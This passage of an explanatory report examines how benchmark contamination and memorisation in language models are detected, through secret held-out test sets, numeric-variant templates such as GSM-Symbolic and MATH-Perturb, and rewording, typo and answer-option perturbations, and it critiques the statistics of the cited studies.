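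MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, has 10,000 public questions that anyone can use to test a model and 10,000 secret ones of similar difficulty and subject matter. If a developer trained a model on the public questions, the model should score higher on them than on the secret ones. With this many questions and scores around 73%, even a gap of 1.5 points would be unlikely to come from sampling error alone.

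Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in dozens of subjects, also has public and secret parts. Its organisers published 2,500 questions and hold others back to check for overfitting. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems written by mathematicians, including many at research level. Epoch AI has published only a few samples and keeps the rest secret.

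Keeping questions secret gives less protection when they come from public exams. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) introduces two benchmarks built from Greek school exams. Prot-Ex uses entrance exams for selective state schools, and Pan-Ex uses the national university entrance exams. The researchers withheld all 64 Prot-Ex entries from 2019 and all 222 Pan-Ex entries from 2026. But the Greek government publishes the exam papers online, so they are withholding only their cleaned-up copies of the questions and answers.

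The 2019 questions had been public for about seven years when Kyriazi and colleagues ran their tests, so any of the four models could have trained on them. The 2026 questions are a better check because Llama 3.1, its Greek adaptation KriKri and Qwen3 all came out before 2026 and could not have trained on them. For these models, the 2026 set would work as a new test year even if the researchers had published the whole dataset, so withholding the questions mainly helps people who test later models.

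Kyriazi and colleagues report that the models ranked in much the same order on the withheld sets as on the public ones. With only four models, two of them three to four times the size of the others, a similar order is not very informative. In the ImageNet study, the ranking held even though every score fell by more than ten points. Detecting overfitting therefore requires comparing the scores themselves.

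### What secrecy costs

An evaluator can run an open model on private machines, but a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so testing it reveals the secret questions to the developer. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several companies this way. They believed that developers do not normally train on such requests, but as a precaution they set aside a few finished problems that they never used. If a later model did much better on the used problems than on these, a leak would be a likely explanation, but such a small reserve could reveal only a large leak. Keeping the answer key private also gives limited protection, since a company that stored the questions could work out the answers.

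Some companies may also see the questions when others do not. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's original problems and received most of them with their solutions. Epoch AI said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed not to train on this material, and Epoch AI kept some solutions back for an independent check. Outsiders cannot verify that a developer keeps such an agreement. Even a developer that does has an advantage, because it can see what kinds of problems to prepare for and can choose between versions of a model by their scores. Selective access is one of Balunovic and colleagues' main objections to private benchmarks.

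Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Scale AI published 50 GSM1k problems as examples. In one of them, Janet wants to hear 20 albums by Saturday and has just finished the twelfth on Thursday. The official answer is four albums a day, which is right only if she listens to nothing more on Thursday. Anyone could check this problem because it was published, but nobody outside the project could check the other 1,155 until Scale AI released them.

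People who cannot see the questions also have trouble knowing what a score means. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some FrontierMath problems turned out to need far fewer ideas than their authors expected. Suppose a new model raises the previous score from 30% to 60%. It may have solved more of these simpler problems, or begun to solve ones that need real insight. Without access to the questions, the essay's author could not check which problems it had solved, and could only wait for the model's release and try it on other problems.

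A test does not stay difficult for long just because its questions are secret. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a report by the technology news outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Its problems took experts a lot of work to write, but were useful for comparing the best models for little more than a year.

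### Secret tests with a release date, or new public ones

Zhang and colleagues recommend that other benchmark creators follow their example and keep a test secret, but commit in advance to publishing it on a set date or once models reach a set score. Developers then can't train on the questions while the scores matter, and outsiders can eventually check the questions. The commitment also limits how long a benchmark's creators can benefit from a mistake that only they could find.

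Balunovic and colleagues prefer to publish everything and rely on new questions. Their project, MathArena, releases the competition problems, the code and every model response, so any researcher can repeat the tests and no company sees the problems before its rivals. This approach is also cheap, because competition organisers have already written and checked the problems. The experiments in their paper cost about $2,000 in model fees, while Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract questions.

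MathArena's results also depend on organisers keeping the problems secret, but only until the day of the competition. It avoids most of the drawbacks of secrecy because the problems are no longer secret when anyone tests a model.

But once a competition is over, its problems are useful for testing only models that already exist. Testing a model released six months later requires a new competition, which may be harder, so the two models' results are difficult to compare. With a secret test, researchers can use the same questions on models released years apart. A secret test can also be long enough to detect a drop of a few points, which a 30-problem competition cannot. And because GSM1k was written to match GSM8k, a benchmark that appeared in hundreds of papers, it could show that people had been misreading GSM8k scores. A new competition has no matching benchmark whose scores it could check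 in this way.

MathArena's approach is usually better for comparing current models, because fairness between companies matters most there and new competitions are held often. A secret matched test is worth creating to find out whether scores on an established benchmark are inflated, provided its creators commit to a release date. Other researchers can check how well the two sets match only once the secret one is released. They can now do this for Scale AI's test by running the audit that *Excess Separability* proposes.

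## Changing the numbers in a problem

Scale AI paid about $150 for each new problem in GSM1k. Changing the numbers in an old problem creates an unseen one much more cheaply, and a computer can do it thousands of times. Researchers can then compare a model's results on each variant with its results on the original question. The *variant gap* is the model's score on the originals minus its score on the variants. This gap should be large if the model relies on remembered answers.

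### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, which is 72. To make a template, a researcher replaces the details that can change with variables and writes down the calculation:

> *Name* sold clips to *x* friends in April and 1/*d* as many in May. How many clips did *name* sell altogether?
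>
> Answer: *x* + *x*/*d*

The template must also constrain *x* and *d* to whole numbers, with *d* at least 2 and *x* divisible by *d*. Otherwise Natalia might sell 50 clips in April and 16⅔ in May. A limit on *x* keeps the story plausible and the arithmetic easy.

With *x* = 30 and *d* = 5, Natalia sells 30 clips and then a fifth as many in May, so the answer is 36. If the name is changed to Omar, with *x* = 84 and *d* = 3, he sells 84 clips and then a third as many, so the answer is 112.

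The wording has to change along with the formula. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in Natalia's problem. If a program replaces "half as many" with "5", a proportion becomes a count, and the answer of 36 no longer fits the question. Errors can also occur when a number appears twice. In another problem, the fact that some chairs hold two people each is given early on and repeated later, so a program that changes only the first mention produces a contradiction.

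### A hundred problems with fifty versions each

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 of GSM8K's test questions and generated 50 versions of each. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges and read ten versions from every template. After testing the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

The 5,000 versions form 50 tests, each with one version of every problem. Each model therefore has 50 scores to compare with its score on the original problems. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was higher than the typical score on the altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers.

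| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
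| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

*A selection from the results. The last three columns are averages over 50 tests.*

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. The drops in the third column are poor support for such a general claim, because GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and o1-mini did slightly better on the altered problems.

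Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread of each model's 50 scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-question test from chance alone, and Gemma's was only 3. With a standard deviation of 3, the best and worst of 50 scores will usually be about 13 points apart. In reply to such criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it again whenever only the names change, so there should be almost no spread. That is a reasonable standard for reliability, but they didn't test pupils on the problems, so nobody knows how close people come to meeting it.

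### Added conditions and irrelevant details

The two right-hand columns of the table come from harder templates. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Nearly every model did worse on the harder templates, but these problems take more steps, so a lower score isn't evidence that the models memorized the originals.

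Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem reveals more than changing its numbers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since the small kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

Memory of GSM8K can't explain this additional drop, because the researchers had already changed the numbers before they added the irrelevant detail. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without the detail and 63.1% with it. A more likely cause is a habit of using every number given, learned from school problems in which nearly every number matters. Some models kept making the mistake even after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, though others improved a lot. This habit is a weakness in practical use, since people's own questions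 are full of irrelevant details. But it is a different weakness from contamination, so the size of these drops shouldn't count as evidence that GSM8K scores came from memory.

### Chance and number size

When Długosz and colleagues reran the main GSM-Symbolic test, their mixed model showed a significant change for only 8 of 20 open models. Some of these eight may be false alarms, since 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one on average even if no model had a real variant gap. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value (the chance of seeing so large a difference if there were no real effect) with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Only Phi-2 passes, with a score that fell from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants.

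The other 19 models may also have a gap. All but one of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Each model answered only 100 originals, once each, so the test could easily miss a true drop of that size in a single model. A drop in nearly every model suggests a real difference between the two sets of questions. But all the models took the same 100 originals, which may happen to be easier than the variants.

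The originals do contain smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and got 0.12. At the size where the gap is largest, the share of numbers at or below that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that the answers were slightly larger in the variants but thought this was harmless, because models handle numbers of that size well. In their check, Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference compounds over several steps. If a solution needs four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, accuracy falls by about 2.3 percentage points.

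Długosz and colleagues adjusted for number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that 48 counts as 1.7 and 480 as 2.7, and including the total in their equation. The variant effect was then no longer significant for four of the eight models. Number size seems to explain much of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.33 times its odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times afterwards. For Gemma 2B, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, but the estimate became uncertain enough to miss the 5% threshold.

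Phi-2's gap remained after the adjustment but disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had the model write a short Python program and let a computer do the arithmetic. Its programs solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so Phi-2 could set up the altered problems but made mistakes in the calculations. Długosz and colleagues attribute the gap to limited arithmetic. Memorization could produce the same pattern, because a model that has often seen 48 + 24 = 72 can repeat it without being good at addition. Phi-2 also scored lower on GSM1k, where the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, which makes it more plausible that the model memorized some of GSM8K. Part of the gap may also come from the prompt, since Phi-2 left many answers blank with the original prompt format but not with the others.

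The re-analysis left out the four OpenAI models and Phi-3-small, and included no newer models. It also left out the problems with added conditions and irrelevant details, so its criticism doesn't apply to the largest drops in the table.

The rerun does cast doubt on some other figures in the original paper, which gives five models exactly the same variant score as their instruction-tuned versions (those trained further to follow requests). Gemma 7B, for example, has 50.0% on the originals and 25.6% on the variants, and its instruction-tuned version also has 25.6% on the variants. In the rerun, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% and 47.7%, so its drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. Długosz and colleagues think changes in the models' files mainly explain such discrepancies. A copying error seems more likely, because in all five pairs the published variant score is closer to the instruction-tuned model's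 rerun score than to the other model's.

### Competition problems

Before GSM-Symbolic, Srivastava and colleagues applied the same idea to MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions (*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, 2024). They converted 2,060 of its 5,000 test problems into programs. Each program has one function that chooses the inputs, one that writes the question and one that works out the answer. They reported gaps of 58% to 80%, far larger than those on GSM-Symbolic.

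Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured the gap. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves the original and three new versions, and the gap is the percentage by which this requirement lowers its score. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals but met the stricter requirement on only 541 problems, a gap of 58%. For 239 of those 541, the researchers had found no way to vary the problem. This gap can never be negative, because a model that fails the original gets no credit for solving the new versions. Inconsistency also widens it. A model with an 80% chance of solving each version would show a gap of 49% even if it had memorised none of the problems. But inconsistency can't be the main cause here, since the gap was nearly as large with one new version as with three.

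Harder and faulty variants are a better explanation for the gap between scores on the original and changed problems. One original has two spinners with single-digit labels and asks for the probability that the product of two spins is an even two-digit number. The program that changes the numbers can replace these labels with five-digit ones and ask about ten-digit products. It can also add up to five labels to the first spinner while the text still gives it four sections. GPT-4 solved the original but offered no solution to any of the three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its original answer was spurious, but a person who understood the original perfectly might give up on the new versions too. The models also weren't told to reason step by step, and the researchers expected better prompts to reduce the gap.

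*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition and adds variations of 100 of them. One problem from 2011 is to find how many points on a grid from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The variation extends the grid to 4680, which changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. Both answers come from the formula 5*N* − 2, where *N* is the size of the grid, so the variation is no harder for anyone who has found the formula. This makes it a much better variant than the one with the spinners.

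Only 37 of the 100 variations change a constant like this. The other 63 change the variable names and the wording but keep the same answer, so a model that has memorized the answer can still get them right. The gap between scores on the original problems and the variations could therefore understate the effect of memorization. When Gulati and colleagues trained a model on the original problems, its score on the variations also rose, from 12% to 33%.

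OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest in the study, with 41.9% on all 522 original problems. The abstract gives its drop on the variations as 19.6 points, but the results section gives 17%, so the exact size is unclear. The other 18 models also did worse on the variations, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, the main results combine the two kinds of variation. Separate results would help, because harder arithmetic could not explain a drop on the 63 renamed problems.

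### Changes that break the old method

A model can memorise a method as well as an answer, and can then apply that method to new numbers without checking that it still works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, staying as close as possible to the original text. The original method still solves the first variant but not the second. Both variants have different answers from the original, and another annotator checked them. The researchers also reviewed every question on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key.

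In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the second variant, the three people give talks in a set order, and consecutive speakers must sit next to each other. The second speaker therefore has to sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in 10 of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it reduced the problem to the original and followed the old solution.

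| Model | Originals | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by only 3% in relative terms on changed problems that the original method could still solve, compared with earlier gaps of 58% to 80%. Step-by-step prompts, carefully checked variants and simpler scoring probably explain more of the difference than progress in newer models, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues give. GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to the GPT-4 that had a 58% gap.

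MetaMath-13B shows the clearest evidence of memorization. MATH has a training portion, which developers may use freely, and a test portion. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems and 5% of the original test problems. On the same-method variants, it scored 7% and 8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared when their details changed. Harder arithmetic is unlikely to explain the drop, because the changes did not lower its score on the test problems. The strongest models showed no such advantage on the originals. For example, o1-mini solved 94% of the training problems and 95% of the test problems.

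The variants in the last column are harder by design, so their larger drops don't measure memorisation in the same way. To estimate how often memorisation caused the errors, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors on problems that it had solved in an easier form. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These are rough estimates, since with 20 errors the 95% interval for o1-mini runs from 22% to 61%, but they suggest that most of the errors were ordinary failures on harder mathematics.

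### Newer models and automatic variants

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) is among the most recent studies to use GSM-Symbolic. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 problems and altered versions of them. When the model reasoned step by step, it scored 1.3 points lower on the altered versions, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. Writing code had made Phi-2 more robust but did not do the same for Haiku, which had little room to improve.

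Barker and colleagues reported much larger drops for three other models in June 2026. In their system, a language model writes the formula and constraints for a problem, chooses new numbers and lists the words to change, so nobody has to write templates by hand. Ordinary code then makes the changes and calculates the new answer. They started with 2,000 GSM8K questions and kept the 1,885 that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had answered correctly. Only 732 of these (39%) produced a variant that passed all the automatic checks.

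| Model | 2,000 originals | 732 variants | Reported drop | Likely drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 | 6 to 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 | 1 to 7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 | at most 12 |

*Drops are in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published counts and assumes that the 732 questions were typical of the 1,885.*

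The reported drops are too large because Barker and colleagues measured them from 100%. Only GPT-OSS started at 100%, because they used only questions it had answered correctly. Gemma 4 got 1,627 of the 2,000 originals right, so it must have solved between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 source questions. Its drop to 74.2% was therefore probably between 6 and 12 points. Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a baseline, because some of its right answers will have been lucky and it would probably have missed a few originals on a second attempt.

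This method can be misleading. On MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.4% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants, but the paper lists this increase as a drop of 3.4 points.

Even the smaller estimates of the gap may not reflect reasoning. Gemma 4 scored 81% on the original GSM8K questions, well below the 95% that GPT-4o scored in 2024, which suggests that something other than difficulty lowered its score. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some long answers broke off early or were in a format their program could not read. They also relied mainly on automatic checks, so some of the 732 variants may be faulty. The study does not settle whether these models have a real variant gap on GSM8K. Neither it nor the test of Claude Haiku 4.5 includes the leading models of late 2026.

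### Interpreting a gap, or the lack of one

Suppose a model correctly answers 72 when Natalia sells clips to 48 friends and then half as many, but fails when the numbers are changed to 30 and a fifth. The model may have remembered the answer 72, or it may find fifths harder than halves. The new question may also be faulty, perhaps because a later sentence still mentions 48.

Having people solve the variants is the surest way to find faulty questions. It takes less work to review by hand the questions that strong models get wrong, as MATH-Perturb did with o1-mini's answers.

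To separate memory from arithmetic, testers can let the model use a calculator or write code, or they can change the numbers in stages. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark with six levels of numerical change. If accuracy falls gradually as the numbers grow, the arithmetic is probably too hard. If it falls as soon as 48 becomes 46 and then stays level, memory is the more likely explanation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers can also change a problem's mathematical constraints. For example, a quadratic equation that factorises neatly may stop doing so when one coefficient changes.

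The best control is to apply the same changes to problems the model can't have seen, such as those from an exam published after its release. Memory can't raise the score on these originals, so any drop on the variants must come from the variants being harder or faulty. If the same method produces a drop of two points on the new exam and ten on an old one, about eight points probably come from familiarity with the old exam. MATH's training and test portions allow a similar but weaker comparison, because a model may have seen some of the test problems too.

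A model with no variant gap may have the ability the exam is meant to measure, or it may have trained on many similar templates. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, and *LPDS* (2026) reuses them with longer lists of names and objects, so a developer could easily generate millions of practice problems. Some methods of detecting contamination can also miss copies with new letters and numbers, according to *DVD* (2026). Srivastava and colleagues planned to keep their programs secret and publish three new sets of questions every quarter. That would stop developers from training on those exact questions in advance, but not from writing similar templates.

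Practice on templates doesn't always carry over to harder problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added condition, using templates that weren't in the test. The model improved slightly on other problems with one added condition but got worse on problems with two. Variants that break the old method can therefore help researchers distinguish practice from broader ability, provided they read the wrong answers as well as counting them. A model that answers 1/12 to the question about the three speakers has probably applied the old method, whereas one that miscounts the possible seatings has made an ordinary mistake.

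## Rewording questions and changing the answer options

Researchers can also keep a question's numbers and change its wording or its answer options. A drop in the score may then be evidence that the model relied on memory or a shortcut, but only if the new version is no harder or more confusing than the old one. The studies differ a lot in how carefully they checked for this.

### What a span of 74.7 points measures

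*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-Hard (harder mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). A language model wrote new versions of each problem, and another model discarded any that no longer had the same answer, leaving about 20 per problem. Some versions were more polite, some retold the problem from the point of view of a farmer or a detective, and others reorganised the text.

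Thakur and colleagues used the results to calculate each model's worst-case accuracy, the share of problems for which it solved the original and every rewording, and its best-case accuracy, the share for which it solved at least one version. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, solved 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems, but its worst-case accuracy was 38.2% and its best-case accuracy was 99.2%.

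Phi-4 would score 38.2% on an actual exam only if somebody searched, problem by problem, for a version that it fails. The gap between the best and worst cases is the share of problems on which at least one rewording changes the outcome, so it grows with the number of rewordings. Suppose a model solves every original problem, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of making it answer wrongly. With one rewording per problem, its worst-case score is 5 points below its original score. With 20, it solves every version of only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the problems, so its worst-case score is 64 points below. The best-case score also rises with the number of rewordings, since a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly get at least one of 20 versions right.

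A separate analysis in the paper comes closer to measuring the effect of a typical rewording. It found that 67.2% of problems changed outcome under at least one rewording, and that a single rewording chosen at random revealed 30% of these. One random rewording therefore changes the outcome on about 20% of problems, which is still a lot of instability but far less than the headline figure suggests. The score changes by less than 20 points, because some of the changes are from wrong to right. Thakur and colleagues don't explain why the total is 67.2% here and 74.7% in the main results.

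Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose many more right answers to rewording than they gain. Much of that imbalance arises because a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain only five points. Stronger models look less dependent on wording when measured by the share of solved problems they still solve under every rewording. On GSM8K, that share was 40% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 6% for the much weaker Mistral-7B.

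Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the typical change per question more directly, although they added irrelevant text instead of rewording the question. Each model answered every question 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before it and 20 times without them. The researchers averaged the absolute change in each question's share of right answers, then subtracted the amount expected from random variation between attempts. On MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2.4 points. Its overall score moved by 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the tenth of questions where the text did the most harm, GPT-5.5 lost an average of 10 points and Mistral Large 3 lost 47.

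Thakur and colleagues made no such correction. They collected one answer per version with randomness set to zero. At that setting, a model almost evenly split between two answers may switch after any small change in the text. Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because rewording also turned 18.5% of the models' most confident right answers into wrong ones.

### Rewordings that may have changed the question

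One GSM8K problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 188 mm. Phi-4 solved a polite version and a version about an artist's studio. It failed a version that split the problem into smaller questions, replying that it did not have enough information. The part of this version that Thakur and colleagues print asks for the thicknesses without stating any, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the rest of the text doesn't state them either.

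Splitting a problem into smaller questions was the most damaging change, turning 48.9% of right answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding blank space. The changes also include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which are hard to make without changing a question's meaning. Only a language model checked that the meaning stayed the same, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare its judgments with people's. When they used other models to write, check and mark the versions, the average span fell to between 60 and 62 points.

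A technical fault, such as answers that were cut short, may have lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, so some of the failures may have little to do with wording. The model solved only 48% of the original GSM8K problems, fewer than the much smaller and older Phi-2 solved in Scale AI's test. It also failed to add up the price of four apples and two oranges when the problem began with "Suppose", which a model released in 2025 should find easy.

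In a small study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models reword ARC science questions for each other and found that scores dropped by 6 to 10 points. The automatic checks confirmed only that each new question existed, differed from the original and was long enough. Navarro Carranza read some of the new questions and found that the models had occasionally added or left out information, errors that the checks had missed.

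### Typos, punctuation and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked much more carefully whether their changes preserved the questions' meaning, and they included two leading commercial models from late 2025. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. Their main results report the effect of the most damaging change in each group, which again overstates the typical effect, so the table below lists some of the changes separately.

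| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score on the original questions* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *81.5%* | *66.4%* | *43.5%* |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Random runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Blank lines at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
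| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −3.2 |

*Drops in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. A negative figure means that the score rose.*

The paper's headline drop of about 21% comes from putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the study. Ordinary paraphrasing hardly affected most models. Claude Opus 4.5 did as well on paraphrased questions as on the originals, so its scores can't depend much on having memorised their exact words, though it could still have memorised their gist. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's standardised prose may be easier for other models to read.

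GPT-5 is the exception, losing about five points on paraphrases. It ran with minimal reasoning, and it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate the effect of a change from variation between runs.

By default, the program that added typos gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, far more than careless typing would produce. Claude Opus 4.5 lost four points on this text, which is a good result, but nobody tested how many points people would lose.

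Romanou and colleagues had people check whether the changed questions kept their meaning. For the riskiest changes (typos, deleted small words, and merged or split words), three experts judged whether the altered question still contained everything needed to reach the same answer. They checked 35 pairs of questions for each benchmark and type of change. GPT-5 also judged 2,400 pairs this way, and its judgments matched the experts' on 94% of the pairs both had seen. It found only five faulty questions, including one where splitting "greater than" damaged the logic. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Faulty questions therefore can't explain the drops in this study, although a question can keep its meaning and still be harder to read.

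Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. Blank lines and quotation marks at the ends of the prompt had the largest effect, with average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67. With six models, that is roughly the result of one model moving three places. Spaces around punctuation had the smallest effect, at 0.91, or about one or two swaps between neighbours. Paraphrases had a slightly larger effect, at 0.84 to 0.89. Several of the models had similar original scores, so some of these swaps would probably have happened if the researchers had only changed the sample of questions, but the study did not measure how many.

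The paper also attributes about half of the variance in most open models' results to changes in the prompt. It divides the variance much as Miller did, but uses different versions of a question instead of repeated attempts at it. This share can be large even when the score does not drop much. Suppose a model always gets 64% of questions right, always gets 4% wrong, and gets the other 32% right in half of their versions. Changes in the prompt then account for half of the variance, but the model still averages 80% however the questions are worded.

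### Typing errors in GPT-5.4's questions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used milder errors, altering one word in ten. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to high.

Neighbouring-key errors lowered the model's average score from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but with 400 questions in each mode, a difference of this size could be chance. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning instead slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

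Swapping letters lowered scores most on GSM8K, where GPT-5.4 fell from 96% to 73% with reasoning on. But the program could also swap digits. If it turns 48 clips into 84, the right answer changes, and a model that correctly solves the problem as printed is marked wrong. In four smaller models, 77% of right answers became wrong when an error changed a number, compared with 33% when it did not. These changed numbers probably explain much of the drop on GSM8K. They also alter what the questions mean, although Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the intended meaning.

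Misspellings can also lower scores substantially. A model normally reads a common word as one or two familiar tokens, but a misspelling splits the word into fragments the model has rarely seen. Adding "um" or "you know" leaves the original tokens intact, and in this study it barely changed the scores. The effect of misspellings also depends on which words contain them. In another experiment, swapping letters in the relevant part of a problem lowered the smaller models' scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points when the same errors were in an irrelevant sentence.

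None of these studies tested people on the reworded questions, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on reworded questions about cause and effect. Small changes in context and framing often made both people and models fail. People averaged 71%, about the same as the best open model. Some sensitivity to wording is therefore normal in people too, and a model can fail a reworded question without having memorised the original.

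### Five changes to one set of options

The question about Amira's cracked bottle had four options, and the correct answer was C, that the water expanded as it turned to ice. Researchers have changed options like these in five main ways.

| Change | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Reorder the options | The same question, with the right answer moved from C to A |
| Add wrong options | Six more choices, such as "The water dissolved the glass" |
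| Replace the right option | "None of the other answers" in place of C |
| Hide the question | Only the four options |
| Remove the options | Only the question, so the model has to write its own answer |

### Preferences for a letter or a position

Early chat models often favoured a particular answer letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found such preferences in 20 models. They attributed the preferences mainly to the models giving extra probability to a letter token such as "A", whatever answer it labelled. A model like this would be more likely to get Amira's question right if the correct answer were at the letter it favours.

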